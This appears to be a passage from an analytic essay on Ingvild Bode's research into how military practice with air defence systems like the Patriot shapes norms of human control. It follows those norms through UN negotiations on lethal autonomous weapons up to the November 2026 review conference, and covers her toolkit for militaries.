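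In the same paper, American officials discuss the Patriot's accidental attacks on friendly aircraft, so states did scrutinise existing practice to some extent. The officials concluded that operator error often causes such failures and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them. They cited a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires adequate training and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. Bode and Watts would find this inadequate, because they think designers gave Patriot crews a task they could not do well. The American government had examined how crews used the automation, but in Geneva it did not ask whether the system was too automated.

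Russia's 2018 paper describes existing automated systems as effective, selective and lawful. *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) adds that autonomy reduces mistakes that stem from an operator's mental state or moral values. It concludes that existing systems should not form a special category in need of restrictions, a position Russia repeated in 2024. Bode and colleagues see a contradiction, because Russia wanted existing weapons left out of the debate but kept citing their performance in it. Russia could consistently argue that states should regulate only where there is evidence of harm, and that existing systems have a good record. But that argument would make the record relevant, and other delegations could then ask about the airliners too.

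### Where distancing belongs

Bode used a simpler scheme in a November 2021 online lecture for the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. The lecture's abstract, *Which practices shape norms?* (2021), contrasts verbal with non-verbal practices and lists only two responses at the GGE: ignoring the emerging norm and, to a more limited extent, positively acknowledging it. The abstract of her 2023 article adds distancing as a third. By then she was writing of public-deliberative and operational practices instead of verbal and non-verbal ones. The new terms are better because engineers and instructors also talk a great deal, and the important difference is that outsiders cannot hear them.

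Distancing is not one of Bode's four types, and the two arguments for it resemble different types. A delegate who says that autonomous weapons are still in the future makes no judgement about the Patriot's crew, so the effect on practice should be much the same as if nobody had mentioned the Patriot. A delegate who says that the Patriot is a separate matter because it has a crew implies that having a crew is enough, which is a form of positive acknowledgement. Bode and Huelss allow their types to overlap, so they could accept both readings. But they expect practice to continue unchanged after ignorance and to become more entrenched after positive acknowledgement, so if distancing can count as either, both outcomes would fit the theory.

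Distancing could also have an effect that neither type covers. If states adopted a treaty with a definition like China's, it would exclude air defence systems. Countries that own these systems could then say that states had considered such weapons and decided not to restrict them, which they could not say if diplomats had merely failed to mention them.

### Silence as approval

According to the 2021 abstract, the debate had "discursively validated" the emerging norm. The 2023 abstract contains only the more defensible claim that participants did not scrutinise it. But Bode kept the stronger claim in her 2023 law journal article, where she wrote that the three responses "positively affirm" norms that come from largely hidden practices.

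This is hard to reconcile with her discussion of targeted killing a few pages earlier. There she notes that some lawyers read silence as tacit support while others deny that it can prove a change in the law, and she concludes that it simply adds to the uncertainty. The same caution ought to apply in Geneva. The claim also does not fit easily with the four types. Bode and Huelss expect that in the case of ignorance, debate and practice do not directly influence each other, and if so, debate can hardly validate a practice.

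Bode could answer that she is describing a social norm, which does not require formal consent. A routine may come to seem acceptable because no one in authority objects to it. That is plausible, but then governments' silence only allows the norm to persist and does not show that they approved of it.

Lawyers who treat silence as consent generally require that a state knew of the conduct and had reason to respond. Governments seldom know one another's target profiles or rules for automatic fire, so their silence about these means little. But they did know about Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns, so a delegation that discussed human control for years without mentioning either is easier to accuse of wilful ignorance.

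Praise is better evidence of approval, but a government may praise a weapon for sound reasons. The Phalanx defends a ship against a missile that is seconds away, often with few civilians nearby. A government can approve of automatic fire in that situation without wanting operators to have a smaller role elsewhere. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that armed forces can keep clear lines of responsibility and control even over systems that attack without live human oversight, if people set operational limits and targeting parameters beforehand. If he is right, a government that praises the Phalanx may be endorsing human control that is exercised earlier but is no weaker. The American paper is hard to read so narrowly, however, because it anticipates that the list of suitable cases will grow.

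Military documents would be the most direct way to tell whether states at the UN validated existing practice or were indifferent to it. If the Geneva debate validated it, officials who write doctrine, buy weapons or review their legality should sometimes cite the debate, or the lack of objections there, when they justify an automatic mode. To show that the debate had an effect, Bode would also need to find that practice became more entrenched after 2014, especially in the countries that praised their own systems. The Pentagon issued its directive two years before the CCW's first meeting on the subject, after reviewing its own past use of autonomy, so American diplomats in 2018 were largely reporting a view their government already held. Bode's team could also ask diplomats whether a silent delegation had considered air defence and judged the crews' control adequate, or had never thought about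 it.

Governments also reveal their views when somebody challenges existing practice. Russia objected to a proposed definition that included its air defences, which is good evidence that it approves of the systems it has, since an indifferent government would not have objected. Many other governments have never had to take a public position on the question, and their silence is not evidence of which side they would take.

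## The case for using public debate to change military practice

Bode wants governments to decide how much control people must keep over weapons, instead of leaving this to the habits of designers and crews. She writes in her 2025 policy note that the standard should come from policymakers' explicit ethical choices. She and Huelss also expect public criticism to change practice more than silence or praise would. These views support the following argument, though the numbering is not Bode's.

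1. Practice with existing weapons has set a low standard of human control. (Empirical)
2. Nobody chose that standard deliberately. (Empirical)
3. States should choose a standard for killing openly. (Moral)
4. Criticism in public debate is the response most likely to change practice. (Empirical)
5. States should therefore scrutinise the weapons they already have, and not only future ones. (Conclusion)

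The argument requires weaker assumptions than Bode's theory of norms does. Governments have a reason to look into weak human control even if militaries merely tolerate it and don't think it appropriate, in which case reform should be easier.

The claim that nobody chose the standard is mostly true. The US Army deliberately cut the training of Patriot crews, and the Pentagon wrote a directive on autonomy in 2012, but no group of governments ever decided that a few seconds to approve the use of force was enough human control. But an unplanned standard isn't necessarily a bad one, since nobody planned most rules of good manners either. The lack of a decision is a problem only if governments ought to have made one, which is a moral claim.

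The word "openly" also goes further than the policy note, because a defence ministry could make an explicit choice in a classified order. Openness matters partly because airline passengers and foreign civilians bear much of the risk and have no say in another country's army. Debate at the UN at least gives their governments a chance to object. States can discuss how much time and information an operator should have without publishing the rules for automatic fire, which might help an enemy by revealing what a particular battery will shoot at.

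Public scrutiny does not necessarily lead to stricter control. States could examine the Patriot in public and conclude that ten seconds is long enough. On Bode and Huelss's account, such approval would entrench the practice, so an open debate could leave human control weaker than silence would. To rule this out, Bode needs a second moral premise, that people should have a real ability to decide about killing. Her reasons for it include accountability and human dignity, but these have to persuade governments that currently think their weapons work well.

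### Can a UN text change what crews do?

If norms form in design offices and training schools, a text negotiated at the UN in Geneva may have little effect on them. Bode and Huelss reply that the effect depends on whether the rules are binding and on how states verify and implement them. The landmine ban is the obvious precedent, but mines were an easier case because inspectors can count them in a depot. Two armies can give operators of the same type of missile launcher very different training, information and authority to refuse, and an inspector could not detect these differences by examining the launcher. States would have to check training records, logs of when crews used automatic mode, and investigations of mistakes, much of which armies guard closely.

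Principles without such detail may even protect existing practice. By 2023 states had endorsed some form of human involvement in the GGE's guiding principles, in a call to action from a summit in The Hague on military AI, and in an American-led political declaration. In Bode's view, the commitment to human control has become a soft legal norm, but the quality of control it requires remains unclear. Existing patterns of use then define that quality, and a government can endorse all three documents while believing that its crews already comply.

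The CCW's consensus rule makes stricter wording hard to obtain. Bode and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 that a willing group of states, possibly from the Global South, lead a process outside the convention. One option is the UN General Assembly, which can act by a two-thirds majority and which states used for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban. The other is a separate forum, like the ones Canada led on landmines and Norway and Ireland led on cluster munitions. New rules could include a positive duty to maintain human control. They could also follow an ICRC proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people, and to limit what the rest can target and where and for how long they can operate.

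Bode and colleagues concede that the major developers would probably not sign a treaty, and that any principles would leave governments some latitude. They think a treaty could still stigmatise the weapons, as supporters of the nuclear ban hope to do with nuclear weapons. Poor human control is harder to stigmatise, because outsiders cannot easily tell a crew that approves every target by reflex from one that checks. A treaty might have more effect through the arms trade. If enough buyers of air defence systems had to show that their operators could question a target, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to design systems that allow this, even in countries that had not signed. Bode and colleagues leave open whether the result should be a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to best practices. A declaration or guide would be easier to agree on, but it would lack the binding force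 that Bode and Huelss consider so important.

A soldier might object, often correctly, that practitioners know better than diplomats what control is possible when a missile is seconds away. An engineer can say how often an operator catches a misclassification in ten seconds, which a diplomat usually can't. But the engineer has no special authority to decide how much risk an airliner's passengers should bear. Practitioners also don't all defend current practice. Some of the sharpest criticism of the Patriot came from Hawley, who had worked on it for the Army.

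### What the GGE wrote about human control

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE to go beyond discussion and formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be, according to a UN meeting report (2025). Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A person within a responsible chain of command must assess the legal obligations. Those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting its types of target, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. The weapon must not significantly change its mission without human intervention, and either people must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to disable itself.

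The draft's definition of LAWS is much broader than the one China proposed in 2018. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. This appears to include air defence systems in automatic mode. Another provision concerns modifications to "existing LAWS", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such weapons do not exist yet. However, the draft leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and governments could use that clause to exclude their air defences.

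The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a chain of command, a limited area to protect, and a crew who could stop it from firing. A government could have cited all of this as evidence of control under the draft. The battery would have done worse under other parts of the draft, which call for realistic testing, proper training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. But states need only reduce automation bias "as much as possible", and the draft sets no minimum for the time or information an operator must have. Commanders who limited a weapon's area and targets in advance could probably satisfy most of the draft even if the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

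Bode (2026) gave a more favourable reading in notes for a UN meeting in Geneva that June. Citing paragraph 20 of a 2026 version of the text, she argued that its measures appeared designed to prevent nominal human control, such as approval by an operator who has no time to check, though she acknowledged that the text did not mention this aim. Her reading fits the provisions on interfaces and automation bias. The limits on area, duration and targets instead restrict what a weapon can do when nobody decides on each attack.

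Campaigners and the ICRC wanted the draft to go further. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also wanted the group to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July draft included a similar requirement, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC welcomed that draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, but criticised it for not banning autonomous weapons that target people. The group had also removed a provision limiting targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

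The ICRC's two additions would affect existing practice unevenly. A ban on targeting people would rule out an autonomous mode for the many loitering munitions that can attack them. A restriction to objects that are military by nature would still let a ship's gun fire automatically at missiles. The ICRC has good humanitarian reasons for drawing the line there, because a missile is never a civilian object. But Bode thinks air defence is where militaries first came to accept a reduced human role, and even this stricter proposal would leave that use largely unchanged. The software could still mistake an airliner for a missile, and the general requirements on testing and reliability would have to prevent that.

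The group still disagreed about the wording on control at its final session, from 31 August to 4 September. Greece preferred "human judgment and control" but could accept "control and human judgment", according to a UN transcript. The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

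The drafts fall short of the public criticism that Bode's argument calls for. The December 2025 version doesn't name any weapon or accident, or describe current control as inadequate. Still, it goes well beyond the eleven principles of 2019. A delegation that wanted to criticise a particular air defence system could already have asked whether its operators understand the interface and whether the army has done anything about automation bias, but now it could cite wording that other states had provisionally accepted.

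### The conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, where members had to decide whether to negotiate. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

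Russia had already blocked the agenda on Monday. Løvold recounts how supporters of a treaty then made concessions step by step to win over Russia and the United States. The proposed binding protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text proposed only to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, delegates had deleted the phrase and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

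The members will now try to draw up an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, but they have not agreed that it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Russia's part in the outcome is clear, but the American part is less well documented. The charge that the United States also weakened the text comes from Løvold and from activists cited by ABC News. It would fit the recent turn in American policy that Bode described to Ruigrok, in which Washington became more open to non-binding rules under President Biden and then moved back towards deregulation. Bode also thinks China has tried to keep more freedom to develop such weapons as its rivalry with the United States has changed, though Løvold's account of the final night does not mention China.

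These events bear out the objection that consensus lets a major military power block binding rules. They don't test whether public criticism changes practice, because the states that met in Geneva adopted no criticism of existing weapons. But they strengthen the 2023 case for leaving the CCW. In the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, Resolution 79/62 passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it. But the resolution only arranged informal consultations, and a government that votes for talks may not be willing to join a treaty without the largest military powers.

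### Changing practice from within

Since 2024 Bode has also worked on improving control without waiting for a treaty. Her policy note contains four recommendations, and defence ministries could begin on most of them alone. She first recommends that governments specify what each person involved in human control is supposed to achieve. An operator might be there to correct the software's mistakes, to stop the weapon in an emergency, to slow a decision down, to take responsibility or to protect human dignity. To correct mistakes, she needs information that doesn't come from the same radar as the software's answer, while in an emergency she needs a stop button and a way to recognise that something is wrong. An army that never specifies the purpose can justify her presence by one and equip her for another.

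Bode recommends that militaries then map where working with a machine widens or narrows people's ability to decide, and judge whether the balance is acceptable for a given level of risk. She acknowledges that this is an ethical judgement. Finally, she recommends that militaries build this thinking into everyday procedures, using research on human-machine interaction in other safety-critical fields. She thinks a purely technical standard would miss part of the problem because the machine also affects how its operator thinks.

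AutoPractices, a project that Bode led with European Research Council funding, turned these ideas into a toolkit. Her team surveyed and interviewed experts and discussed a draft with them at two workshops in 2025. By July, 47 people had taken part, including lawyers, engineers, campaigners, and current and former military personnel. An interim report, the Center for War Studies' *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), defines human agency as the linked capacities to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that changes how the system is used. An air defence operator with ten seconds and one source of data can still change how the system is used, but has little capacity to understand it, foresee its effects or deliberate.

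The report lists practices for each stage of a system's life, from before its development to its retirement. For example, designers should give users ways to notice when the system is not working as planned. The participants also warned against reducing human decisions to a veto or to "nominal approval". In June 2026 Bode singled out two practices from the finished toolkit. Users should be able to check a system's output against other sources and report their doubts to its designers. Militaries should keep records that carry concerns and known risks along the chain of command.

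Better records might have helped in 2003, because exercises before the war had exposed the weakness of the Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment. Cross-checking would help an analyst reviewing a list of suggested targets more than it would help an operator facing an incoming missile. Bode concedes that the practices depend on an organisation being open to feedback. The Army's modest changes to Patriot training after the shootdowns suggest that this is a serious limitation. Bode has not yet shown that the toolkit has changed how any military works.

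Companies can also set limits, because they design the software and decide the terms of sale. But Bode told Ruigrok that the United States was putting more pressure on firms that try to restrict military uses of their technology. When Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, though another court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

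Bode presents work inside militaries as complementing law. She told Ruigrok that she still hopes for binding rules, but that "even then" ministries, trainers and industry would have to put them into practice. Her earlier writing already treated implementation as necessary for public criticism to work. In that respect, the toolkit completes the 2023 argument by adding detail that diplomats had left out.

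The earlier argument relied on public debate to correct military practice. Under the toolkit, practitioners are also expected to act first and correct their own practice, with or without a debate. This is a sensible response to the deadlock in Geneva and would improve human control if armies adopted it. But it does less to satisfy the moral premise that states should choose the standard openly. An army could adopt every practice in the toolkit and still keep its rules for automatic fire secret, leaving the governments of the people at risk with no say in them.
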